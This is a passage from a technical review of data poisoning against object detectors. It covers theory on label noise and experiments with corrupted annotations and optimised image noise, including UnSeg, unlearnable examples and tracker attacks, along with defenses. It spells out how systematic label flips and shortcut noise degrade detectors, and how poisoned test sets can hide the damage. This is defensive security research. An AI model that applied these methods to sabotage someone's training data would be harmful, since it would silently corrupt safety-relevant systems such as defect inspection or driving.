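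Pretraining can also help an attacker. A public starting model gives the attacker a good copy of the victim's internal features. If developers leave those features mostly fixed, the attacker can more easily calculate pixel changes that exploit them. Shafahi and colleagues relied on an already trained model in this way when they succeeded with a single poisoned image.

### What learning theory proves about label noise

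Learning theory studies how much data is needed to guarantee a given accuracy. Most of its results on noise concern two-class classifiers, not detectors, but they let us test the argument above under precisely defined conditions.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys these results. If each label flips at random with probability η, a classifier's apparent error on the noisy data is

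apparent error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

With η = 0.2, a classifier with a true error of 5% appears to have an error of 23%, and one with a true error of 30% appears to have an error of 38%. The better classifier still looks better, as it does for any η below 1/2. But the gap has shrunk from 25 points to 15, so it takes more data to see which is better. In the guarantee Diochnos proves, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

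This gives a rough way to compare label noise with image poisoning. Suppose that altered images are worth nothing at all, so that each one just removes an example. The table shows how many clean examples 1,000 partly corrupted ones would be worth:

| Corrupted share | Labels flipped at random | Images altered until useless |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 578 | 880 |
| 25% | 250 | 750 |
| 40% | 40 | 600 |

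The first column comes from a worst-case guarantee, so real models may lose less. Still, it suggests that a wrong label does considerably more harm than a missing example, even if the errors are random.

An attacker who chooses which labels to falsify can do much more damage. Diochnos shows that falsifying slightly more than ε/2 of the labels is enough to force an error of ε. The attacker picks a region containing a share ε of the data and flips just over half of the labels there. The learner, which picks the answer that agrees with the most labels, then gets the whole region wrong. Falsifying just under 12% of the labels could therefore produce an error of nearly 24%.

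The difference comes from letting the attacker choose the examples. If the examples the attacker may touch are chosen at random, and the attacker decides only whether to flip each label, the learner can still tolerate any rate below 1/2, with no more data than it needs for random flips.

Attackers who can replace whole examples, both input and label, are harder to stop. Diochnos gives a classic proof that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if an attacker controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the data, even if those examples are chosen at random. For an error of 10%, that share is 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose one rare kind of input makes up 10% of honest data, and the attacker replaces 1 in 11 examples with that input and the wrong label. The remaining honest examples of that input make up 10/11 × 10% of the data, which is also 1 in 11. The right and wrong labels then appear equally often for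 that input, so the learner cannot determine which is correct.

In this attack, the false labels still cause the damage, and changing the inputs lets the attacker put those labels where honest examples are scarce. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that if the attacker also chooses which examples to replace, the lowest error a fixed decision rule can guarantee is twice the corrupted share. If 12% of the data is corrupted, this error is 24%, about the same as Diochnos gets from false labels alone.

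### When noisy inputs are worse

*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) and *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* both describe feature noise as generally less harmful than label noise. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) comes close to the opposite view, calling label noise "much easier" to deal with. It studies a setting in which every example can have corrupted features, the learner doesn't know how often each feature is wrong, and the test uses clean inputs.

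In a simple case based on their construction, a machine has two yes/no sensors, A and B, whose true readings agree 90% of the time. The correct label always equals the true reading of one sensor, but the learner doesn't know which. In one possible world, the label follows A, and A's recorded reading is wrong 10% of the time. In the other, the same is true of B. Either way, the learner sees two sensors that each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, however much data it has, so any rule it picks will have an error of at least 5% in one of them.

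A modest number of examples with clean readings would show which sensor determines the label, because one sensor would match it every time. Cheraghchi and colleagues identify the lack of clean examples as a serious obstacle in their setting. The two views are therefore compatible, since altered inputs do little harm when enough clean ones remain but can prevent learning when none do. The steel researchers altered more than half of the samples in a class, so their attack was of the milder kind unless they altered nearly all of them.

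Even when every training input is noisy, the harm can be mild if the noise is random and the same for every feature. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained small neural networks on images of handwritten digits in which each pixel had a 75% chance of being replaced with random noise. They left the labels unchanged. People could barely recognise the training images, but the networks classified 80% to 90% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

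Averaging explains most of this. With 75% of the pixels replaced, the average training image of a "3" keeps a quarter of its contrast, while the random noise largely cancels over thousands of images. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived that very wide networks under heavy noise assign a new image to the class whose average it most resembles. Smaller networks behaved in much the same way. Averaging preserves less of the flaws in photographs of steel, because they appear in different places and at different sizes.

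*Attribute noise robust binary classification* (2019) shows that, for a linear classifier trained with squared loss, flipping all the features of an example together doesn't change the ideal decisions if it happens less than half of the time. Flipping every feature has the same effect on a linear rule as flipping the label, so the limit of 1/2 is the same as for label flipping.

### Attackers who optimise the pixels

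The simple argument treats an altered image as a separate case that has little effect on ordinary ones. Real networks use the same parameters for every image, so each training step on one image also changes the answers for others. For a small step on a training image x′, the change in the model's output for another image x is roughly

step size × K(x, x′) × (target for x′ − prediction for x′)

K measures how strongly training on x′ changes the network's prediction for x, and it is larger for images that the network treats as similar. Tahmassebpur and colleagues use the version of K for infinitely wide networks, called the neural tangent kernel. Training on a blurred scratch mostly changes the predictions for other scratches, and because the blurred image has its true label, it moves those predictions toward the correct label.

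An attacker who can calculate K, or estimate it with a similar model, can look for an altered image that changes the scores of objects it should not affect. For example, the attacker could slightly change the pixels of a scratch correctly labelled "minor" so that the network treats it as similar to a particular severe crack. Training on the scratch would then push the crack's score towards "minor", much as a false label on the crack would. Feature collision works this way, and gradient matching exploits the same weakness more generally.

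Zhao and colleagues' survey of data poisoning also describes attacks that keep the original labels and alter the images by solving a two-level problem. The inner level trains a model on the altered images, and the outer level adjusts the pixels to make that model perform as badly as possible. The argument about ordinary and unusual inputs does not limit how well these attacks can work.

Formal theory gives no general protection either. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) proves that any learner that can withstand correctly labelled poison must also be among the most data-efficient possible, a property few known algorithms have. The definition of a correct label is also stricter in theory than in practice. In the version Diochnos describes, an attacker who alters an input enough to change its true class must also change its label. A real attacker who smears away a scratch would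 keep the old label.

Theory therefore explains the steel study's weak image attack if the attack used ordinary blur or poor lighting, but not if it used optimised pixel changes.

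## Experiments that corrupt only the annotations

Several research groups have tested these predictions by training detectors on unchanged images with corrupted annotations. Most used random label noise and scored the detectors on correct test annotations. The loss of accuracy varied widely. In one experiment, random class errors in 20% of the annotations reduced accuracy by 6%. In another, moving every box by 20 pixels in the same direction reduced accuracy by 35%.

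### One type of error at a time

Ryoo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on COCO in 2023. They trained Faster R-CNN with each of the four annotation errors separately, then with all four together. The scores below are AP averaged over the ten COCO thresholds, on a scale of 0 to 100. With correct annotations, the detector scored 37.4.

| Error | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
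| Wrong class | 36.5 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| Moved or resized box | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| Deleted record | 37.1 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Invented record | 37.1 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| All four together | 35.7 | 33.1 | 29.9 | 26.6 |

Wrong classes did the most harm and invented annotations the least, but no single type of error lowered the score by more than 2.4 points. The class errors were about as mild as such errors can be, because each false label was drawn uniformly from the other 79 COCO classes. Ryoo and colleagues chose this kind of noise because realistic confusions, such as buses labelled as trucks, would need a separate design for each dataset.

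At high rates, the combined errors did far more damage than the sum of the four separate losses. At 20%, they lowered the score by 10.8 points, while the separate losses add up to 6.6. At 5%, they lowered it by 1.7 points, about the same as the separate losses added up (1.9).

Part of the reason is that "20%" in the combined setting means 20% of each type. Suppose the errors are independent and there is one invented record for every five real objects. Out of 100 objects, 20 lose their records. Of the 80 that remain, about 51 keep both the right class and the right box. The 20 invented records bring the total back to 100, so nearly half the records are wrong, and a fifth of the real objects are treated as background.

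At 40%, the same arithmetic leaves about 22 correct records in every 100, with 40 objects missing. Faster R-CNN's AP fell to 1.0 in this setting. Almost four out of five records were wrong, so the collapse is much less surprising than it would be if only 40% were wrong.

The combined errors also changed the mix of mistakes the detector made. Ryoo and colleagues estimated how much fixing each kind of mistake would raise AP at a threshold of 0.5. Fixing cases where the detector mistook background for an object would have added 4.0 points after clean training and 7.2 after training with all four annotation errors at 20%. Fixing wrong classes would have added about 4 points in both cases. Training with only one type of annotation error hardly changed the mix.

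### Differences between detectors

Ryoo and colleagues repeated the combined test on five other detectors. OHEM is a version of Faster R-CNN that concentrates on the training examples with the highest loss. RetinaNet and FCOS are both single-stage detectors, but only RetinaNet uses anchors. ATSS adapts its rule for choosing positive training examples to each object. DINO uses a transformer.

| Detector | AP, clean | AP, 20% | AP, 40% | Share of AP kept at 20% |
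|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 26.6 | 1.0 | 71% |
| OHEM | 37.7 | 25.3 | 0.3 | 67% |
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 27.6 | 1.8 | 76% |
| FCOS | 36.5 | 29.7 | 9.0 | 81% |
| ATSS | 39.4 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 82% |
| DINO | 49.0 | 36.5 | 15.5 | 74% |

OHEM was the least robust of the six, although it slightly outperformed plain Faster R-CNN on clean data. It concentrates training on high-loss examples, which are often the hard ones that a detector most needs to learn from. But false annotations also have a high loss, so OHEM concentrates training on them too.

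Much of DINO's advantage on faulty data comes from being a better detector to begin with. It had the highest AP at every error rate, and Ryoo's group concluded that newer detectors tolerate faulty annotations better. But at a 20% error rate, DINO lost the most AP points (12.5) and kept a smaller share of its AP than FCOS or ATSS. It kept the largest share only at 40%, where it had lost more than two thirds of its AP.

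The backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, mattered about as much as the detector design. When all four errors were set to 20%, the AP of Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt backbone fell from 43.0 to 34.8, keeping 81% of its clean value. With a backbone that uses deformable convolutions, which learn what image positions to sample, AP fell from 41.4 to 27.4, keeping 66%. That backbone's lead over the standard one shrank from 4.0 points on clean data to 0.8.

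### Shifted boxes and wrong classes on PASCAL VOC

Most of these errors have no consistent direction, but Goswami (2020), in *Impact of Data Quality on Deep Neural Network Training*, tested a systematic one. He used the six animal classes of PASCAL VOC, an older public dataset of photographs, and a Faster R-CNN already trained on COCO. In two experiments, he shifted every training box by the same distance, 10 or 20 pixels both horizontally and vertically. In another, he mislabeled 10% of the objects in each class. He scored each detector against both correct test annotations and test annotations with the same kind of error.

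| Training annotations | mAP, correct test annotations | mAP, equally faulty test annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87.1 | – |
| Boxes moved 10 pixels | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| Boxes moved 20 pixels | 56.8 | 68.1 |
| 10% wrong classes | 80.9 | 44.2 |

The damage from shifted boxes depended on the animal. With a 20-pixel shift, the score on correct test annotations was 84.2 for cats but 29.1 for sheep. Object size probably explains much of this difference, because cats are often photographed close up, while sheep tend to be farther away. If a detector learns the 20-pixel shift perfectly, its box for a square object has an IoU above 0.5 with the correct box only if the object is at least 109 pixels wide.

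The last column matters to anyone who buys annotated data and sets part of it aside for testing. When classes were wrong, faulty test annotations exaggerated the harm. If the detector correctly finds a dog that is labeled a cat in the test set, the evaluator counts a false alarm for dogs and a missed cat. Even a perfect detector would score only about 81 on a test set with 10% of its classes wrong. The same proportional loss would lower the score of Goswami's detector from 80.9 to roughly 65, so faulty test annotations explain only part of the fall to 44.2.

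When the boxes were shifted, the faulty test annotations instead hid some of the harm. The detector had learned the shift, so its boxes agreed better with test boxes that had the same shift. An owner who tested on the poisoned file would have seen mAP fall by 4.4 points after a 10-pixel shift, when the true loss was 12.3 points. An attacker who makes the same error throughout a dataset can therefore damage the detector and make the test understate that damage.

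Goswami also trained on smaller, correctly annotated subsets of his 2,961 training animals. Using 150 animals per class gave an mAP of 86.6, and using 50 per class gave 83.0. Discarding 90% of the animals therefore lowered mAP by 4.1 points, less than the 6.2-point drop from mislabelling 10% of them.

This fits the theoretical estimate that a wrong label does more harm than a missing example, but is weak evidence for it. The test sets differ because he scored the smaller experiments on only 150 or 50 animals per class. The detector had also learned all six animals from COCO before training began, so it needed few new examples. Losing 90% of the training data would probably do more harm to a detector learning unfamiliar steel flaws.

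### Class errors and box errors together

Li and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, using all 20 classes and mixing random class errors with random box errors. The class rate is the share of objects with a wrong class. The box rate is the maximum error, as a percentage of the object's width or height, and applies to the edges of every box. These are the mAP scores at a threshold of 0.5:

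| Maximum box error | No wrong classes | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 75.5 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| 40% | 59.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.9 |

Even with 60% of the class labels wrong, the detector kept about four fifths of its accuracy. In theory, errors spread evenly among 20 classes should not make any wrong label more common than the correct one until the error rate passes 95%. By contrast, the effect of box errors rose sharply with their size, from a loss of 2.7 points at a maximum error of 20% to 18.9 points at 40%.

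Small random box errors also do more damage than the score at a threshold of 0.5 shows. On COCO, Li and colleagues combined 20% wrong classes with box errors of up to 20%. The score at 0.5 fell 12%, from 54.5 to 47.9, while the average over all ten thresholds fell 24%, from 31.4 to 23.9. With both rates at 40%, the score at 0.5 fell to 29.7 and the average to 10.3.

Comparing these results with Goswami's gives some idea of how much the direction of box errors matters. When errors range up to 20% of an object's width, the average error is 10%, or 20 pixels for an animal 200 pixels wide. Detection scores fell 2.7 points with random errors of that size and 30.3 points with a consistent 20-pixel shift. The comparison is rough because 20 pixels is far more than 10% of a distant sheep's width, and the two studies used different classes and training.

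Another experiment by Li and colleagues produced consistent errors without an attacker. They trained a detector on a tenth of COCO, used it to annotate 123,000 new images, and trained a second detector on those annotations. The first detector scored 40.5 at a threshold of 0.5. The second had about ten times as many training images but scored only 41.5, compared with 54.5 for a detector trained on the full set of human annotations. The gain was plausibly small because a machine annotator tends to make the same mistakes on similar objects, so the mistakes don't average out over more images.

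### Street scenes

Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, trained a small single-stage detector called SSD from scratch on 5,985 images from KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes for self-driving car research. They made the class errors systematic by picking images at random and changing the class of every object in them to the next one on a fixed list. With half of the images affected, about half of all cars had the same wrong label. The box errors, deleted annotations and invented annotations were random.

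Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, ran a similar test with a newer detector, EfficientDet-D0, and far fewer images. They used 598 images from KITTI and 698 from BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, and averaged the results of three training runs. They did not test class errors. For the other three types, they used two levels:

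- At the lower level, they deleted 20% of the boxes, added one false box per image, or changed the boxes in 20% of the images by a factor of 0.1, presumably a tenth of their size.
- At the higher level, they deleted 50% of the boxes, added five false boxes per image, or changed the boxes in 20% of the images by a factor of 0.2.

The table gives the share of accuracy lost. The 2019 figures are for cars only, and the 2025 figures are averages over all classes.

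| Dataset, detector and amount | Wrong class | Moved boxes | Deleted boxes | Invented boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, SSD, 25% | 20% | 8% | 6% | 11% |
| KITTI, SSD, 50% | 39% | 20% | 18% | 7% |
| KITTI, EfficientDet, lower | – | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| KITTI, EfficientDet, higher | – | 26% | 38% | 29% |
| BDD100K, EfficientDet, lower | – | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| BDD100K, EfficientDet, higher | – | 22% | 34% | 10% |

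In the 2019 experiment, consistent renaming did more harm than any other single error at both rates. It taught the detector to call cars something else, and it should also have taught it to mistake objects of the class before "car" on the list for cars. Smaller differences in the 2019 rows may not mean much. For example, inventing boxes in 50% of the images did less harm than inventing them in 25%, probably because of chance variation between training runs rather than a real benefit.

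Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that missing annotations did the most harm at their higher corruption level, but moved boxes did more harm at the lower one. Their overall conclusion that missing annotations do the most harm depends on the amounts of corruption they chose. Between the two levels, they raised the share of deleted boxes from 20% to 50% but kept the share of images with moved boxes at 20%.

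Differences in the original number of annotations per image also explain most of the gap in the last column. The KITTI images had about five annotated objects each, and the BDD100K images had about 18. Adding five false boxes per image therefore nearly doubled the KITTI annotations but increased the BDD100K annotations by only 28%.

Training set size also seems to matter. Deleting half of the boxes reduced accuracy by 38% with 598 KITTI images but by only 18% with 5,985. The two experiments also used different detectors and accuracy scores, but theory does predict a smaller loss with more images.

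Chadwick and Newman then tried to filter out the errors with co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each learns only from examples on which the other has a low loss. Networks learn correctly labelled examples faster, so a label with a high loss is more likely to be wrong.

The filter worked very well on random errors. With moved, deleted and invented boxes all at 50%, it raised AP from 0.317 to 0.605, close to the 0.629 of clean training. With consistent renaming in half of the images, it raised AP only from 0.385 to 0.456. At that rate the wrong class appears as regularly as the right one, so the filter can't use loss to separate them. It did much better when only 25% of the images had renamed labels, raising AP from 0.506 to 0.613. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) has since adapted the method to real-time detectors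 that learn from machine-made labels.

### Very small objects

Box errors are especially harmful when objects are tiny. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained FCOS, with a target-assignment rule designed for tiny objects, on aerial photographs in which the average object is 12.7 pixels across. Random box errors of up to 30% nearly halved its mAP, while deleting or inventing 60% of the labels lowered it by less than 2 points.

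The contrast is less extreme than it sounds. The detector's mAP was only 15.8 with correct annotations, so losing 2 points would reduce it by about an eighth. The percentages also measure different things. "30% box noise" changed every box by up to 30% of its size, whereas "60% missing labels" left 40% of the records intact.

Still, box errors of similar relative size reduced detection accuracy more for tiny objects than for ordinary ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Zhu's detectors lost 13% of their accuracy with errors of up to 20%, while the PASCAL VOC detector that Li's group trained lost 3%.

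| Maximum box error | FCOS, AP at 0.5 | Faster R-CNN, AP at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| 10% | 34.7 | 44.0 |
| 20% | 30.2 | 39.3 |
| 30% | 24.3 | 29.0 |
| 40% | 18.4 | 15.4 |

The likely reason is target assignment. Only a few candidate locations fit inside a box 12 pixels wide, so if the box moves by 4 pixels, the detector may have no well-placed positives left for that object. Zhu and colleagues note that this damages the class scores as well as the boxes. Faster R-CNN started well ahead of FCOS but finished behind it, which is consistent with its steep decline on COCO.

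Random class errors did less harm than box errors on this dataset. With 40% of the class labels wrong, mAP fell from 15.8 to 13.7 for FCOS and from 17.0 to 14.1 for Faster R-CNN. Some rare classes had much more severe losses. FCOS's score for swimming pools fell from 4.7 to 0.3 with only 20% of the labels wrong, although Faster R-CNN's score for pools did not fall until the rate reached 40%.

### Deletions that follow a pattern

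Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, compared random and patterned deletions. They trained YOLOv3, an older YOLO model, to find drones in thermal video. In one version they deleted 25% of the annotations at random, and in another they deleted the annotations from 25 consecutive frames in every 100.

They also measured two quantities that AP does not capture: the hit rate (the percentage of drones found) at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, and the hit rate after adjusting each detector's threshold so that it gives 2.4 false alarms per minute.

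| Training annotations | Hit rate, threshold 0.5 | Hit rate, equal false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% deleted at random | 94.1 | 97.2 |
| 25% deleted in consecutive frames | 83.2 | 90.8 |
| 50% deleted in consecutive frames | 34.7 | 56.0 |
| Boxes moved at random, by about 10% of object size | 29.9 | 87.8 |
| Invented boxes in 25% of frames | 97.8 | 94.1 |

Random deletions barely affected performance once the threshold was adjusted. As theory predicts, they lowered the confidence scores without making drones much harder to tell from background. Consecutive deletions at the same rate reduced performance by 6.7 points, compared with 0.3 for random deletions. Koksal and colleagues explain that a drone may hold a certain pose for only a short stretch of video, so deleting that stretch removes every correct example of the pose.

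However, random deletions look less harmful than usual in video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a drone without an annotation in one frame usually has one in the next. Discarding half of the frames entirely also did no harm.

In the row for moved boxes, the detector found only 29.9% of the drones at the fixed threshold of 0.5 but 87.8% at a lower threshold, because moving the boxes had lowered its confidence scores. Invented boxes raised the scores. At 0.5, they hardly changed the hit rate but increased false alarms from 2.4 to 9.7 per minute.

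Goswami's *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* (2020) describes an extreme case of patterned omission. He continued training a Faster R-CNN, already trained on 21 classes from OpenImages, only on images with no annotations for those classes. After 100 training steps, the detector found 71% of the cars in the validation set. After 300 steps, it found 2% of the cars and no aeroplanes or dogs. When he continued the training on a plain grey image instead, the detector still found 92% of the cars.

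Goswami suspects that many of the unannotated images contained cars, dogs and other objects, and that the detector therefore learned to treat such objects as background. The grey image can't confirm this, because it lacks the textures and shapes of a real street as well as the cars. A better control would be real photographs checked for missing annotations.

### From random errors to a deliberate attack

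Random noise only partly imitates careless annotators. *Narrowing the Gap* (2022) compared hand-drawn boxes with accurate ones and found that errors grew with the size of the object but mostly centred on zero. In *KαLOS finds Consensus*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026) criticise most noise experiments for assuming uniform errors, because real annotators confuse particular classes and misplace some edges more than others. In *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) treat box errors as having an average size that reflects how tired the annotators were.

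An attacker's label changes can be much less random than a tired annotator's mistakes. Suppose the 80 COCO classes were equally common and an attacker could change 20% of the class labels. That would be enough to rename every object in 16 classes. The detector would learn the wrong names for those classes, and their AP would fall to about zero. For Faster R-CNN, the average over all classes would drop by a fifth, or 7.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for random errors at the same rate. An attacker targeting only one class would need to change 1.25% of the labels, and the average would fall by less than half a point.

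Few experiments make all the errors in the same direction, but those that do generally report serious harm. *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (2024) adds a medical example to the shifted animals and renamed cars. In separate tests, researchers shrank or enlarged every training box around a bleed by up to 10%. Even these slight errors in size kept the detector from learning precise boxes. Missing annotations harmed the detector's robustness most.

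None of these experiments measured how often a detector makes the errors the steel attackers wanted, such as giving a severe flaw a minor grade. They also provide little evidence about the latest detectors. The 2025 street-scene study used EfficientDet, which dates from 2020, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of all four error types on YOLO26 or a similar model.

They do help to interpret the steel result, though. Random errors of any one type, at rates of 10% to 15%, lower Faster R-CNN's score on COCO by less than 2 points. If the steel researchers had scattered their false labels at random over a large dataset, a rate below 12% would probably have had little effect. The "potentially significant errors" they report suggest that the false labels were systematic or concentrated in a few classes, or that the dataset was small.

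## Experiments that corrupt only the images

Altering the pixels while leaving every annotation correct can do very little harm to a detector or ruin it. In one experiment, a detector trained on heavily compressed photographs lost about a tenth of its accuracy. In another, a detector lost 87% of its accuracy when every training image contained faint optimised noise. The outcome depends mainly on whether the alteration predicts the label and on how many unaltered images remain.

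### Poor-quality training images

Many studies of image quality degrade only the test images, so they are not evidence about poisoning, in which a detector trains on corrupted images and then runs on clean ones. For example, in *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) ran an already trained YOLO11m detector on compressed and computer-generated versions of 2,126 street scenes and found that even small changes to the images altered its detections.

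*On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (2020) comes closer. It compares a detector trained on ordinary photographs with one retrained on JPEG-compressed photographs. The ordinary detector lost 22.5% of its mAP at JPEG level 15, while the retrained one lost only 10.8% at level 10, which discards more detail. The researchers appear to have compressed the test images to the same level as the training images, so missing detail in the test images probably caused part of the 10.8% loss. The retrained detector still learned to detect objects despite the heavy damage to its training images. *Lost in Compression* (2022) found that retraining had a similar benefit for three detectors on infrared images.

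Two other experiments mixed degraded images with clear ones:

- *Benchmarking performance of object detection under image distortions in an uncontrolled environment* (2022) trained a small YOLO model on COCO, with each type of distortion applied to 5% of the images, about 5,900 per type. The model's robustness to distortion rose by 31.5% on average.
- *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022) added 22,571 images with realistic video artefacts to a detector's training data. Its scores on the most heavily compressed footage improved marginally for every class.

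These gains were all measured on degraded test images. A steel mill with good cameras would need a detector that works on clear images, and one trained only on compressed images might do worse on those. Compression can also do more harm to images of steel than to street scenes, because it can erase a scratch a few pixels wide. Still, the results fit the theoretical argument that ordinary degradation acts much like augmentation.

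### How noise becomes a shortcut

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced a type of optimised noise that people can barely see but that makes images useless for training a classifier. It was meant to protect privacy by letting people publish photographs without helping anyone train a face recogniser. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey of such methods, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, therefore call the person who alters the images the protector and the person who trains on them the adversary. For the owner of the trained model, the effect is the same as image poisoning.

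The noise δ for an image x with the correct label y solves

minimise loss(model(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

An attacker can produce a bad model by adding noise that makes the training loss smaller, because a model learns from its errors. If the noise alone raises an object's score for its correct class to 0.99, the error signal from that object shrinks to 0.01, and its shape and texture have almost no further influence on training. The model finishes training with excellent scores on the noisy images but fails on ordinary test images, which don't contain the noise.

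Researchers call this a shortcut. The simple theoretical argument that image poisoning is mild does not apply here, because it assumes that the alteration does not predict the label, and the attacker designs this alteration to predict it.

The pattern can be simple. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) used synthetic patterns that changed pixels by at most 6 of the 255 brightness steps and reduced a classifier's accuracy to 13.54%. The patterns were linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the pixel values was enough to tell which class each belonged to. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) later showed that the noise can work without being linearly separable, and that networks often learn some useful features from these so-called unlearnable datasets even when their test accuracy is low.

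### UnSeg and the DINO detector

The strongest evidence that image poisoning can ruin a detector comes from a study of segmentation, the task of outlining objects pixel by pixel. In *UnSeg*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a noise generator from the Segment Anything Model, a large public segmentation model, and trained it on 44,320 images. The trained generator can add noise to new datasets without further optimisation.

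The noise changes each pixel of a protected object by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, and other pixels by at most 2. Whoever applies it must be able to alter the images and indicate where the objects are, but does not need to know which model someone will train or for what task. In the main experiments, Sun's group altered the whole training set, left the annotations correct and tested on clean images.

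These are the results on COCO, as AP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds:

| Model | Output | Clean training | UnSeg noise | Share of AP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 backbone | Outlines | 43.7 | 4.0 | 91% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-Tiny backbone | Outlines | 45.0 | 2.7 | 94% |
| DINO | Boxes | 48.7 | 6.1 | 87% |

The paper reports a 92% fall for this segmentation task, which is between the figures in the first two rows. For DINO, the text reports a reduction of 42.6%, but the paper's table shows a fall of 42.6 points, which is 87% of the original score. DINO appears to be the only object detector with a published result of this kind.

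DINO's AP fell the most on large objects, which are normally the easiest to detect. It dropped from 62.9 to 2.4 for large objects, from 51.9 to 5.7 for medium ones and from 31.1 to 9.3 for small ones. A likely reason is that a large object has more noisy pixels, which provide a clearer shortcut. The noise is also stronger on objects than around them, so a detector could learn to draw its boxes around the noise.

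Ryoo and colleagues trained a DINO detector with all four types of random annotation error at 40%, and it still had an AP of 15.5 on COCO. UnSeg reduced DINO's AP to well below that without changing any annotations. Correct labels alone therefore don't protect a detector from altered images, just as they don't protect a classifier.

The damage from corrupting images can depend greatly on the method used. Sun and colleagues compared several methods on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, using Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone. AP was 26.4 with clean training. It fell to 6.2 with UnSeg, 9.3 with synthetic patterns like those described above, and 12.0 with a method that filters the images differently for each class. A fourth method, which generates noise by a fixed mathematical process, lowered it only to 25.4. The methods limit their changes in different ways, so the comparison does not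 test them at equal strength.

The attacker's choice of surrogate, the model used in place of the one the victim will train, matters too. UnSeg tunes its noise generator against a surrogate. With the usual surrogate, the noise lowered a combined segmentation score on ADE20K from 39.7 to 11.7. With one based on ResNet-50, the score fell only to 35.6. A weak result from one image attack, such as the one in the steel study, may therefore reflect a poor choice of surrogate.

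Object trackers provide a second test on models that predict boxes. A tracker receives an object's box in the first frame of a video and predicts its box in later frames. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Unlearnable Examples*, added noise to the training videos and measured the average overlap between predicted and true boxes in clean ones:

| Tracker | Clean training | Noisy training |
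|---|---|---|
| SeqTrack | 74.7 | 2.1 |
| OSTrack | 71.0 | 18.0 |
| HIPTrack | 77.4 | 43.2 |

The group trained the noise generator on a much simpler tracker, so the attack did not require access to the victims' models. The training took seven hours on one graphics card. OSTrack's training loss was lower with the noise than without it, as expected if the tracker had learned a shortcut. Wu and colleagues attribute HIPTrack's smaller drop in performance to its design, which builds on an already trained tracker and keeps it fixed.

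### Pretraining and simple treatments

The HIPTrack result suggests that earlier training on clean data gives some protection. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Priors Backfire* using CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten equally common classes. They trained all of a pretrained ResNet-18 classifier on noisy images. When trained on clean images instead, it scored 84.10%.

Six earlier types of noise left the pretrained network's accuracy between 23.17% and 82.72%. The original 2021 noise left it at 61.82%, although the same noise kept the accuracy of a classifier trained from scratch consistently low. A pretrained network can connect the features it already has to the labels instead of relying on the noise.

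Attackers can adapt to pretraining. Li, Xu and colleagues designed noise that pulls a pretrained model towards a wrong class, and it lowered accuracy to 14.40%. UnSeg also did notable damage to a segmentation model whose pretrained part stayed fixed. Pretraining should still weaken many image attacks on detectors, but it is not a reliable defense.

Simple changes to the images before training can weaken the noise as well. Sun and colleagues tried four treatments on a segmentation model called DeepLabV3, using PASCAL VOC. The score is the mean IoU between predicted and true regions, as a percentage:

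| Treatment of the noisy training data | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Gaussian filtering (a mild blur) | 7.3 |
| Adversarial training | 23.1 |
| Adversarial training adapted to segmentation | 28.5 |
| JPEG compression | 44.8 |
| Clean data, for comparison | 75.1 |

Adversarial training repeatedly adds the most harmful small changes it can find to the training images, so that the model stops relying on faint patterns. JPEG compression takes far less computation and worked better here, recovering more than half of the lost accuracy. It discards faint detail, including much of the noise.

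Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, got better results from changes in colour, though they used a classifier rather than a detector. They altered all 31,367 training images of German traffic signs, using one noise pattern per class, and tested on clean images. When trained on unaltered images, the classifier was 99.90% accurate.

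| Largest pixel change (of 255 steps) | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.10% | 99.86% |
| 8 | 22.38% | 99.59% |
| 16 | 10.6% | 96.05% |

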